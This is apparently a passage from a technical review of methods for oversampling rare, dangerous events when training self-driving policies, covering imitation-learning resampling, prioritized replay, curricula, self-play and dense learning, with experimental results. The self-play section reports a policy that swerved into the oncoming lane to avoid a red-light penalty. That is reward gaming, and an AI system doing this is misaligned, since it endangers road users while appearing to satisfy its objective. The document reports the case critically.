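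Bronstein and colleagues sorted driving segments into ten equal buckets by difficulty and set a probability of sampling from each bucket. They used buckets because their dataset was too large to fit in memory and its storage did not allow quick access to individual segments. In one version, each bucket's weight is the difference between its highest and lowest difficulty scores. Because the scores have a long tail, the hardest tenth of segments supplies about 57 percent of the samples and the easiest tenth about 2 percent.

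Another version changes the mix during training. The weight of bucket k at step t is

q_k(t) = (1 − m_k) · α^t + m_k

where m_k is the bucket's average difficulty score and α is 0.999975. At the start every bucket has a weight of 1, so the policy sees the natural mix. The weights are halfway to their final values after about 28,000 steps. By the end of training, at 200,000 steps, the hardest tenth supplies about 35 percent of the draws and the easiest about 1 percent.

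Engineers can also keep ordinary driving in every batch. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project to retrain the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, adds "retention samples" equal to 25 percent of the human driving frames in each batch. The training target for these samples is the plan that the existing model produces. They are meant to keep the retrained network close to its earlier behaviour, although this also preserves any faults the earlier model had.

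### Waymo's resampling experiment

Bronstein and colleagues tested their sampling schemes on a planner trained on more than 14,000 hours of driving, split into over 5 million ten-second segments. The planner combined behaviour cloning with adversarial imitation, in which the policy drives in simulation and a second network is trained to distinguish its trajectories from the recorded ones. They trained each version ten times and tested it in closed loop on 20,000 randomly chosen segments from a later period. In the table, a failure is a collision, leaving the road or straying from the route, and route progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver's.

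| Training data | Collisions (%) | All failures (%) | Route progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46 ± 0.09 | 3.33 ± 0.20 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 ± 0.09 | 3.28 ± 0.13 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 ± 0.11 | 5.91 ± 0.13 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 78.0 |
| Hardest 1 percent | 1.39 ± 0.06 | 3.66 ± 0.13 | 79.4 |
| Fixed oversampling by score range | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 3.07 ± 0.17 | 80.7 |
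| Gradual shift to harder segments | 1.25 ± 0.04 | 2.92 ± 0.11 | 80.5 |
| Hardest and easiest tenths together | 1.28 ± 0.07 | 2.94 ± 0.12 | 80.0 |

Ten times as much ordinary data made no measurable difference. Oversampling difficult segments reduced collisions by roughly 15 to 20 percent, and the standard errors were small enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Total failures clearly fell only under the schemes that kept more easy driving. Training only on the hardest tenth, or oversampling it heavily, gave the lowest collision rates on difficult segments but left the planner no better on easy ones, and sometimes worse.

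The other road users in this test replayed their recorded movements, so if a planner slowed down unexpectedly, a car that would have braked in reality could hit it from behind. The researchers therefore repeated part of the test with simulated road users that react. The planner trained with fixed oversampling still crashed less than the one trained on a random tenth of the data (1.16 against 1.47 percent), but it made less progress along its route (75.5 against 84.6 percent).

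A collision in 1.46 percent of ten-second segments means about one every 11 minutes. American vehicles are involved in a police-reported crash about once in 10,000 hours of driving. Even allowing for light contacts that nobody would report, the planner crashed far too often to be deployed, and oversampling only lengthened the interval between collisions to 13 or 14 minutes. The hardest tenth of the segments also numbers about half a million, so the planner had plenty of difficult examples. The experiment is good evidence that resampling helps with common failures, but it does not test whether resampling helps with an event that occurs once in a million segments.

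### Correcting for the oversampling

The same paper tested importance weights, which undo the effect of oversampling on the average loss. Every 1,000 steps, the program calculated the planner's average loss in each bucket and drew more segments from the buckets with high loss. In the stronger setting, the hardest tenth soon made up at least 75 percent of the draws. Without importance weights, the planner collided in 1.06 percent of test segments, the lowest rate of any version. With full weights, it collided in 1.99 percent, considerably more than with no oversampling. A milder setting showed the same pattern, with collisions in 1.32 percent of segments without weights and 1.63 percent with full weights.

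This fits the worked example, where half of all draws were critical and full weights amplified the noise from ordinary driving. In Waymo's stronger setting, an ordinary bucket had an average weight of at least about 3.6.

One version with full weights did do well, colliding in 1.16 percent of segments. It added a term that lets the loss weights depart slightly from the exact correction. A larger departure brought the collision rate back up to 1.49 percent. The researchers compared more than twenty versions on the same test set, so some of the best results are probably due partly to luck.

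### How far to concentrate on the hardest episodes

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used the same difficulty model to study how narrow the selection should be. The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained on all 6.4 million segments, the hardest 10 percent (400,000) or the hardest 1 percent (40,000). The two smaller sets came from a separate period.

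"Imitation Is Not Enough" compares behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation with BC-SAC, which adds a reward to behaviour cloning. The reward penalizes the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The paper counts a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Method | Training segments | Failures, hardest 1% of tests (%) | Failures, all tests (%) | Route progress, all tests (%) |
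|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 9.74 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 6.85 | 94.1 |
| Adversarial imitation | All | 7.28 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| Adversarial imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial imitation | Hardest 1% | 4.24 | 3.79 | 93.1 |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |
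| BC-SAC | Hardest 1% | 3.61 | 3.38 | 75.0 |

Training on the hardest 10 percent of episodes reduced failures in the hardest tests for every method, but for adversarial imitation it did not change the failure rate over all tests. Selecting only the hardest 1 percent was too narrow. Behaviour cloning then failed more often in the hardest tests than with the hardest 10 percent, and over all tests it did much worse than with no selection.

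The reward made BC-SAC far more robust to the choice of data but reduced its progress along the route. Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of adversarial imitation by type. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the adversarial imitation failures, a replayed road user ran into the policy's vehicle after it had departed from the recorded path. Some of those collisions would not happen if other road users could react to the vehicle. Others may have happened because the vehicle drove more slowly than people behind it would expect.

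### Selecting from the policy's own mistakes

A learned policy gets into situations that the human drivers in a recorded archive did not. If it brakes slightly late, it ends up closer to the car ahead than any of them were and has no example of what to do next. DAgger deals with this by letting the policy drive, asking what an expert would have done at each moment, and adding the answers to the training data.

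Prakash, Behl and colleagues found in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020) that plain DAgger stopped helping after two rounds in the CARLA simulator. Performance then declined, even in the town and weather used for training. They think this happened because most of the new data showed driving straight along a lane, which made close encounters with other road users a shrinking share of the total.

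They therefore kept only critical states. Given some measure H of how useful a state s is, they selected those with

H(s) > α · max H

where α is a threshold below 1. They tried several measures, including the policy's uncertainty, the size of its error relative to the expert, and its error in braking alone. They included the last because most collisions and red-light violations happened when the policy failed to brake enough. In another version they simply kept turns and junctions.

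In each round the policy drove for about 15 hours, and about two hours of the first round passed the threshold. These replaced randomly chosen expert recordings in a training set fixed at ten hours. As the policy improved, fewer states passed the threshold, and training stopped when a round produced less than half an hour of them. The fixed size keeps the data from filling up with either easy driving or emergencies. Prakash and colleagues warn that too many reactions to rare events can lead to unwanted behaviour such as excessive stopping.

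In dense simulated traffic, the complete method raised the share of completed trips by 16 percent over the best earlier method, reached 87 percent of the expert's performance and cut the collision rate by an order of magnitude. These figures combine the effects of selecting critical states and fixing the size of the training set, so they don't show how much each contributed. The method also needs an expert program that can give the right action at any moment. A simulator can provide one because the position of everything in it is available, but on the road a person would have to label the states afterwards or take the wheel.

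### Recent driving models

The planners in Waymo's experiments received road users' positions from other software. Many newer models are end-to-end, and some, known as vision-language-action models, also generate written reasoning about the scene. Dangerous recordings for such models are harder to find because they must include every camera view the vehicle uses, but much of the footage of rare events comes from dashboard cameras that face only forwards.

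In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make this footage usable. Their system estimates how the camera moved through the scene, then uses a video model to generate the five missing side and rear views. Much of what these views show is therefore invented, although the event in front of the vehicle is real. They fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, on the results and tested it in closed loop in scenes with cyclists, work zones, complex intersections and uncommon vehicles.

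Before fine-tuning, the model collided in 58.8 percent of the scenes. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories reduced this to 11.1 percent. Versions trained on data that included long-tail recordings, whether real or completed by the generator, collided in 0 to 5.6 percent. Random data gave most of the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from fine-tuning itself, although Liu and colleagues present the results as a significant improvement in robustness. The percentages also fit a test of only 17 or 18 scenes. If the test was that small, the version trained on random data crashed twice and the versions trained with long-tail data crashed once or not at all, a difference that could easily be chance.

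Small test sets are a general problem here. *RoCA* (2025) examined rare manoeuvres such as three-point turns in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, but did not report the collision rate because there were too few samples for a stable estimate. It reported the distance from the recorded trajectory instead, which is more stable but can miss a collision.

*Improving While Deployed* (2026) takes its training data from human takeovers and uses held-out takeovers for its closed-loop test. A simulator reconstructs the recorded scenes so that the policy can drive through them. These scenes suit the test well because they are situations in which a human driver took over from the policy's predecessor. A separate open-loop test covers ordinary driving, with 15,202 frames from 154 segments without takeovers, but it evaluates the component that ranks candidate trajectories, not the policy's own driving.

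### What fleet operators report

Waymo describes its search for rare events in *WOD-E2E* (2025), the paper for a public dataset of difficult driving. Waymo says its logs span millions of miles, the vast majority of them uneventful. It searches them with hand-written rules and AI models that interpret images and text, then sorts the results into eleven categories. These include cut-ins, construction zones, cyclists, unusual objects on the road such as animals or furniture, and "Spotlight", for scenes that people picked by hand.

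This account explains how Waymo selected scenes for a public dataset, but it does not show whether the same search supplies training data for the vehicles that carry passengers, or how many dangerous episodes the rules miss. To estimate the number missed, someone would have to check a huge random sample of the logs by hand, because these events are so rare. The categories also include scenes that are unusual but safe, such as some construction zones.

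Bronstein and colleagues looked through a random subset of Waymo's data and judged that in about half of the segments, nothing moved except the recording vehicle. Another quarter included other road users, but not necessarily close enough to affect the vehicle. They suggest that a fleet operator could use the difficulty score to send vehicles to places where difficult situations are common and to store only the more useful logs. Their experiment did not test either use.

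### The limits of repeating what experts did

Oversampling changes how often the policy sees each recording but not how many different recordings there are. Suppose 5 million segments include 50 in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and half of all training draws come from those 50. Over 5 million draws, the policy sees each of them about 50,000 times. Almost every batch contains one, so the noise described by Liu and Feng largely disappears. But the policy is still learning from only 50 drivers. By the σ/√n rule, the average over their 50 encounters differs from the average over all such encounters by about 14 percent of the spread between encounters, and repeating the recordings does not reduce that error.

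With so many repetitions, a large network can also learn to recognize each scene and reproduce what that particular driver did. If the driver swerved left because the next lane was empty, the policy may associate the van with swerving left. In a new scene with a car in that lane, the memorized manoeuvre causes a crash. During training, *Improving While Deployed* shifts the data by small random amounts along and across the direction of travel. Such shifts make exact memorization harder, but the policy still trains only on the dangers in the original recordings.

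Lu and colleagues' behaviour cloning results are consistent with this. Training on the hardest 1 percent of the driving (about 110 hours) gave worse results than training on the hardest 10 percent (about 1,100 hours), even in the hardest tests. The smaller set was also narrower, so the experiment can't show whether memorization or a shortage of data caused the worse results. Either explanation is a reason to collect more distinct episodes before increasing the repetition.

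Imitation has another weakness that more recordings would only partly fix. Expert drivers seldom crash, so the data contain almost no examples of actions that would have failed. The imitation loss can be almost the same for a policy that passes a parked car with ten centimetres to spare as for one that scrapes it. In Lu and colleagues' sample of failures, small sideswipes of this kind made up 16 of the 40 for adversarial imitation and 8 of the 40 for BC-SAC. They suspect the imitation method was insensitive to such contacts because it had no explicit penalty for collisions.

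## Resampling experience in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning penalizes a driving policy for crashes in simulation, such as scraping a parked car. But as the policy improves, it crashes less, and its experience becomes mostly uneventful. Engineers can then raise the share of dangerous experience by replaying stored crashes more often, starting episodes just before a conflict, or picking harder scenarios for the policy to drive next. Replay needs no extra simulation, but it cannot add a kind of crash that the policy has never had. The other two methods produce new driving experience.

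### Replaying surprising experience

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep recent experience in a replay buffer. The buffer holds transitions, each consisting of a state s, the policy's action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From random batches of transitions, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far off the estimate was:

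δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count less. If the network predicted a reward of 0 for coasting towards the car that cut in, and the vehicle crashes and receives a penalty of 1, the error is −1.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replay transitions with large errors more often. They draw transition i with probability

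P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

The priority pᵢ is |δᵢ| plus a small constant, so that every transition can still be sampled. When the exponent α is 0, every transition is equally likely to be sampled, and a larger α favours transitions with large errors more strongly. Another version, which is less sensitive to outliers, sets the priority to 1/rank, where the transition with the largest error has rank 1.

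The table gives results for a hypothetical buffer of 10,000 transitions, 10 of which are crashes. Each crash has an error of 1, and every other transition has an error of 0.01. Each batch contains 32 transitions, the size that Schaul and colleagues used.

| Sampling rule | Crashes as a share of draws | Average crashes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 0) | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Proportional to error, α = 0.6 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
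| Proportional to error, α = 1 | 9.1% | 2.9 |
| By rank, α = 0.7 | 7.9% | 2.5 |

With uniform sampling, about one batch in 31 contains a crash. Schaul and colleagues' setting of 0.6 for the proportional rule multiplies the number of crashes sampled by about 16, and their setting of 0.7 for the rank-based rule multiplies it by about 79.

To correct for this oversampling, they multiply each update by an importance weight with its own exponent β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer:

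wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

With β at 1, the weights completely undo the oversampling. Under the proportional rule, β starts at 0.4 and rises to 1 by the end of training. In the example with α = 0.6, a crash drawn at the start counts about a third as much as an ordinary transition, so crashes have about five times their natural influence. By the end, a drawn crash counts 6 percent as much, and crashes have their natural influence again. Schaul and colleagues argue that a small bias does little harm early on because the policy is changing anyway.

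Even with full correction, the network learns from each crash in many small steps instead of a few large ones that can disrupt training. The weights also amplify the noise from ordinary driving only slightly, because an ordinary transition has a weight of 1.015 here, compared with 2 in the earlier example where half of all draws were critical. But 98 percent of draws are still ordinary, so most of that noise remains.

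Schaul and colleagues tested the method on 49 Atari video games, and it beat uniform replay in 41 of them. They clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 for stability. In training a driving policy, the same clipping would turn a crash penalty of 1,000 into a penalty of 1, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the penalty for a very rare crash has to be large.

### Surprise is not the same as danger

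The TD error measures surprise, so it shrinks once the network correctly predicts that late braking leads to a crash, and replay shifts to other transitions. This is often desirable because the transition just before the crash now leads to a state with a low value. Its error therefore grows, and priority moves back towards the moment when braking would still have helped. A near miss can also get high priority if the network predicted a crash and the vehicle escaped.

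Schaul and colleagues warn, however, that the TD error can be a poor guide to which experiences to replay when rewards are noisy. When cut-ins that give the policy identical observations end differently, no single value estimate can be right for all of them. Their errors stay large, so replay keeps selecting them even though the policy learns nothing new from them.

The size of the buffer is a harder limit. In the Atari experiments, the buffer held the latest million transitions, which at ten transitions per second is about 28 hours of driving. A vehicle has a police-reported crash about once every 10,000 hours of driving, so a policy that drove as well as a human would usually have no crash in its buffer to prioritize. Engineers could store crashes separately. Schaul and colleagues mention an earlier method that sorts experience into two buckets, for positive and negative rewards, and draws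 a fixed fraction from each. But crashes kept from early training come from a less skilled policy, and the current policy may never get into those situations.

### Raising the rate of a rare event

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, make rare events more frequent in the simulator instead of resampling the replay buffer. They assume that engineers know how often these events occur naturally and can control their frequency in simulation. Importance weights then correct the estimated value of each state to match the events' natural frequency.

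In a hypothetical traffic state, the car ahead makes an emergency stop with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the policy then loses 100 points on average. Otherwise the policy loses 0.03 points to discomfort. The value of the state is therefore about −0.04, of which emergency stops contribute −0.01. With natural sampling, the estimate stays near −0.03 for thousands of visits, until a single loss of 100 points pushes it far below the true value.

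If the simulator instead produces the stop on one visit in four, the weight of a stop is 0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004, so each stop contributes 0.0004 × −100 = −0.04. The weight of an ordinary visit is 0.9999 / 0.75, or about 1.33, and 1.33 × −0.03 is also −0.04, so every visit gives the correct estimate. This rate works so well because emergency stops account for a quarter of the expected loss. That share isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training and adjusts the simulator's rate to match. In practice, the loss varies from one stop to the next, which leaves some noise in the estimates.

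The method assumes that the rare event is independent of the policy's actions. A burst tyre on the car ahead fits this assumption well, but a crash depends on how the policy drives. Engineers would therefore have to raise the rate of the emergency stop, which may or may not lead to a crash. Frank and colleagues estimate the value of a fixed policy, and improving the policy is a further step. They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems and a network planning task, so its benefit for driving is an extrapolation.

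### Reweighting recorded trajectories

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings with rewards attached, without further trial and error. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, deal with datasets in which most trajectories are poor and a few are good. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the behaviour in their data, so the many poor trajectories hold them back. The remedy is to sample whole trajectories with weights such as

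wᵢ ∝ exp((Gᵢ − V(s₀)) / T)

Gᵢ is the total reward of trajectory i, and V(s₀) is the expected total reward from its starting state, so a trajectory isn't favoured just because it had an easy start. A lower temperature T favours the best trajectories more strongly.

Driving data have the opposite imbalance, with many good trajectories and very few bad ones. If 10 of 1,000 recorded episodes end in a crash and score −1, while the rest score 1 from similar starts, a temperature of 0.5 reduces crashes from 1 percent of the draws to less than 0.02 percent. The policy then copies fewer mistakes, but this leaves almost no evidence for estimating which actions lead to a crash. Some offline algorithms compensate by assigning low values to actions that are scarce in the data. This discourages the actions that led to crashes, but also emergency swerves, which are scarce because drivers rarely need them.

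High returns can also reflect luck. A driver who runs a red light and meets nobody arrives early and scores well, so the weighting favours that trajectory. The theory behind the method assumes that the same action always has the same result, although Hong and colleagues found that the method can still work when outcomes are random. For driving, it might be safer to apply the weights only to the part of training that copies behaviour, and to learn the values from all the data, with crashes oversampled.

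### Starting episodes close to danger

If each simulated episode starts as another car crosses into its lane, the policy trains on a cut-in every few seconds instead of driving for hours between them. Dense learning, for example, starts episodes in critical states.

Many large driving simulators do not target danger in this way. GIGAFLOW, the Apple simulator used in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), places up to 150 vehicles at random positions on a map and discards placements in which they overlap. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) take starting positions from recorded traffic. They acknowledge that this limits variety and suggest generating starts that lead to rare interactions.

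Starting episodes close to danger has two drawbacks. If every episode begins at the lane line, the policy never learns to leave more room beforehand. Some starts also make a collision unavoidable. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on recorded scenes in the Waymax simulator, 41.7 percent of its collisions came from scenes that began with the vehicle already touching something, typically a pedestrian. If training favoured starts that had led to crashes, it would repeatedly choose scenes like these, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

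### Choosing the next scenario

Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, applies the idea of surprise to whole scenarios. After each episode, the program scores the scenario by the average size of the errors in the value estimate. It then either draws a new scenario or replays an old one with probability

P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_staleness

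P_score gives more weight to scenarios with large errors, and P_staleness to those that the policy has not driven for a while, whose scores may be out of date. The mixing factor ρ lies between 0 and 1. If a cut-in always ends in a crash, the outcome soon becomes predictable and its score falls, but the score stays high if the cut-in ends in a crash half the time. The method therefore tends to choose scenarios at the edge of the policy's ability, but like prioritized replay, it can also keep choosing scenarios whose outcomes are random. Jiang and colleagues tested it on procedurally generated video games.

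Risk-averse methods select episodes by bad outcomes instead. They often maximize the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst few percent of episodes. A basic version would run 1,000 episodes, train on the worst 10 and discard the other 990. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out that this wastes most of the simulation and can discard every episode in which the policy happened to try a good strategy. Their sampler learns which conditions lead to poor returns and draws them more often, with importance weights to correct for the change. Early in training, the policy also learns from its successes under those conditions, and training later narrows to the worst returns. Their benchmarks include a simulated driving task.

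Level replay comes to sample scenarios with unavoidable crashes less often, whereas a risk-averse sampler, which favors scenarios with the worst returns, samples them more often. Engineers who use a risk-averse sampler therefore need to remove these scenarios first.

### Searching for the best order of scenarios

Surprise and bad outcomes are indirect measures of how much a policy will learn. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead choose mixtures of training scenarios by how well the resulting policies drive. In each round, ten candidate mixtures train ten policies for 25,000 steps each. The program selects the policies that do best on a separate set of scenarios, then copies, combines and mutates their mixtures for the next round. The trained policies also carry over, as in Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

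After 12 rounds, or 3 million training steps, Ye and colleagues averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed six-stage sequence lasting 300,000 steps. The danger rises and falls across the stages. The policy starts in dense traffic, moves to calm, well-spaced traffic, and then practises fast, dense interactions from step 75,000 to step 150,000. It continues on sparse roads with difficult boundaries, then in slow traffic with long times to collision, and finally in smooth traffic with few disturbances.

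They compared this sequence with three alternatives that started from the same 400 recorded Waymo scenes. Replay uses the recorded traffic unchanged, Curriculum goes from easy to hard, and CAT generates adversarial traffic. The figures below are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Training strategy | Collisions, Waymo (%) | Collisions, nuScenes (%) | Left the road, nuScenes (%) |
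|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.2 ± 1.1 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 2.0 |
| Curriculum | 15.2 ± 1.3 | 22.9 ± 3.7 | 9.2 ± 4.0 |
| CAT | 16.2 ± 1.9 | 20.0 ± 2.5 | 10.6 ± 2.6 |
| Six-stage sequence | 13.2 ± 3.1 | 21.9 ± 4.9 | 5.3 ± 1.8 |

On the Waymo scenes, the six-stage sequence had clearly fewer collisions than Replay, but its lead over Curriculum could be due to chance. On nuScenes, CAT had the lowest collision rate. The six-stage sequence was better at staying on the road there, but its collision rate was no better than Replay's, within the error margins. The score that guided the search may partly explain this, because completing the scenario accounted for 60 percent of the weight and avoiding collisions for only 25 percent. Searching for training mixtures tends to improve whatever the score rewards, so a score meant for safety would have to give crashes more weight.

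The experiment also does not show that the order of the stages matters. Replacing the search with random sampling made the results much worse, but Ye and colleagues did not test the six stages in a different order. Every policy in the table crashed in at least 13 percent of the scenes, so the comparison concerns frequent failures.

### Letting conflicts arise through self-play

In self-play, many copies of the same policy share the roads and get in each other's way, so nobody has to find or design the conflicts. In GIGAFLOW, the copies also differ in driving style, because the simulator gives each one its own random weights for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights, driving smoothly and so on. Some drive cautiously, and a few drive against traffic. No copy has access to the others' weights, so each has to handle drivers with unknown intentions.

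A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, according to the figure Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, so they would have about 1,900 crashes over that distance. Training should produce many more, because the copies start out driving badly and some have little reason to avoid a collision.

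Even at this scale, the training resamples its experience, because the network soon learns to predict the outcome of ordinary driving accurately. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than the network expected. They discard up to 80 percent of the samples because their advantage is close to zero, and describe this as a variant of prioritized replay. Such samples contribute almost no gradient in this kind of training, so discarding them changes the average gradient far less than removing all ordinary driving would. But discarding 80 percent of the samples raises the share of those that remain by at most a factor of five, so most of the crashes that the policy learns from must come from the large amount of driving.

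### What self-play achieved on crashes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy in closed loop on benchmarks that it had not trained on. It collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios (1.3 percent) and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios (0.4 percent). They reviewed every collision and attributed all 15 in nuPlan to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. They judged only five of the Waymax collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the developers' own judgements, though they published videos of the incidents.

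In GIGAFLOW itself, the trained policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents on average. This average is not comparable to the human figure of 829,000 kilometres, because the researchers reduced the random disturbances for this test and set every vehicle to prioritize safety. The policy also shared the road with copies of itself, so it encountered no drunk or distracted humans.

Once collisions in the simulator became extremely rare, software errors caused most of those that remained. Some vehicles registered as off the road because the map had gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes. Such errors are surprising and reduce the policy's reward, so a rule that favours surprising failures would replay them often. The researchers had to watch videos of the incidents and fix the causes by hand.

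Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to repeat the approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, training much smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their better network trained on 57 years of driving. Across three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator, it collided with vehicles at a broadly similar rate to GIGAFLOW, but its overall driving scores were far lower, at 17 to 29 compared with 92 to 99. Their other network trained on 630 years of driving and collided more often, so the amount of experience alone does not determine safety.

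Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and attribute most of them to a difference between the two simulators' definitions. In 16 percent, however, the policy swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line and avoid the penalty. Learning from penalties generally carries the risk that a policy will find unsafe ways to avoid them. More practice at red lights would have reinforced the dangerous manoeuvre, because it avoided the penalty in the simulator.

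Huge amounts of data may not be necessary either. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on a nuPlan benchmark, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, using a thousandth of the data and similar total computing power. It also points out an accidental form of resampling. When simulations run without waiting for one another, the faster ones contribute more data. In CARLA, those are the scenes with fewer vehicles, so the training set contains too much easy driving.

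### Self-play from camera images

GIGAFLOW gives its policy the exact positions of nearby vehicles. Rowe and colleagues extend self-play to policies that drive from images. Training a large image network by trial and error is too slow, so they first train a small teacher that receives the positions, then use it as the expert in DAgger to train the image-based student.

When training the teacher, Rowe and colleagues sample segments in proportion to the size of their advantage raised to the power 0.85, with weights that partly correct for the uneven sampling. Turns, yielding and narrow escapes therefore appear more often. When training the student, however, they discard any teacher trajectory that includes a collision or leaves the road. This keeps the student from copying failures, but it also leaves the student with no examples of how to make an impact less severe when even the teacher cannot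 avoid a crash.

Rowe and colleagues then adapted the self-play student to real camera images and tested it in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Its driving score was 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. Its average speed in collisions was 1.95 metres per second instead of 5.27, or about one seventh of the impact energy for the same vehicle. These speeds don't measure how often either network collided. In the most adversarial scenes, the self-play student scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the network trained on human driving. When they reviewed these scenes, they found that the network trained on human driving often outran the attacking vehicles, whereas the self-play student yielded and got stuck.

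A further comparison separates the effect of self-play from that of closed-loop practice, in which the student's own driving affects what happens next. With a simpler version of the student, imitation alone scored 18.6, practice among vehicles that did not learn scored 30.1, and self-play scored 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from closed-loop practice. In the second hardest group of scenes, the student trained without self-play did slightly better (15.1 against 13.1).

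Self-play also leaves gaps that more driving may not fill. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) finds that engineers can tune self-play drivers to a chosen collision rate, but it also takes a first step towards extra training for behaviours that are scarce in the data. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues observed a mild case in CARLA, where their policy pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching, and both vehicles braked in time but then stayed stopped.

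## Dense learning, or training only on safety-critical states

Self-play produces many conflicts, but in most of its training steps nobody is about to crash. Dense learning deletes those steps and trains only on safety-critical states. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University developed the idea, and Feng and colleagues described dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL) in *Nature* in 2023. D2RL trains the simulated background vehicles that test an automated car, rather than the car's own driving policy. In a study published in 2026, researchers trained the policy itself.

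### One episode, step by step

In an invented episode of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second long, a neural network controls the background vehicles and earns 20 points if the car under test crashes. At steps 61 and 62, a vehicle ahead on the right has a chance to cut in, and at step 62 it does. The car brakes, and for the next 28 steps no crash is imminent. At steps 91 and 92, a vehicle behind on the right has a chance to move into the car's lane. It does so at step 92, and the two collide at step 100. D2RL processes the episode like this:

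1. The simulator runs all 100 steps as usual.
2. A criticality test checks every step and marks steps 61, 62, 91 and 92 as critical.
3. The program deletes the other 96 steps from the training data.
4. It reconnects the four that remain, so that step 62 leads straight to step 91 and step 92 leads straight to the crash.
5. It passes the 20 points back along this shortened chain.
6. It updates the network, using only the choices at the four critical steps.

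The program discards any episode without critical steps. If an episode has critical steps but no crash, the program keeps those steps and gives them a final reward of zero, so near misses stay in the training data.

Reconnecting the steps makes it easier for the network to link the crash to the cut-in. The algorithm that Feng and colleagues used, proximal policy optimization, estimates each action's advantage by adding up temporal-difference errors:

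A = δ₀ + γλ·δ₁ + (γλ)²·δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the error at the step itself, δ₁ the error at the next step, and so on. The discount γ and a second factor λ are both at most 1, so later errors count for less. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and all value estimates are close to zero. In the full episode, the crash comes 38 steps after the cut-in, so the cut-in gets 20 × 0.95³⁸, or about 2.8 points. In the shortened chain, step 92 is only two links after step 62, so the cut-in gets 20 × 0.95², or about 18 points.

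The full chain also adds the errors from all the steps in between. Early in training, these errors are mostly noise, because the value estimates start out random and crashes are too rare to correct them quickly. Feng and colleagues give an example of such a chain, a simulated crash in which 28 uncritical steps separated the cut-in from the lane change that left the car trapped.

### Which steps are safe to delete

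D2RL has an exact definition of an uncritical state. Let q(s, a) be the expected total reward after action a in state s, and let v(s) be the average of q(s, a) over the actions that the policy might take. The state is uncritical if

q(s, a) = v(s) for every action a

In other words, nothing the background vehicles do in that state affects the expected outcome. Such a state contributes nothing to the average gradient. Each sampled action contributes q(s, a) · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing that action. Averaging over the actions gives

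Σ π(a|s) · v(s) · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = v(s) · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0

The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope.

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and one parameter controls the choice. The fraction ∇π/π is then +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. If both actions are worth 5 points, each sample contributes +2.5 or −2.5 to the gradient. These contributions average to zero, so they add only noise. If the first action is worth 10 points and the second is worth nothing, each sample contributes +5 or 0. The average is 2.5, and training makes the first action more likely. States where all actions are worth the same, as in the first case, are exactly uncritical and satisfy the main condition of Theorem 1, so deleting them reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

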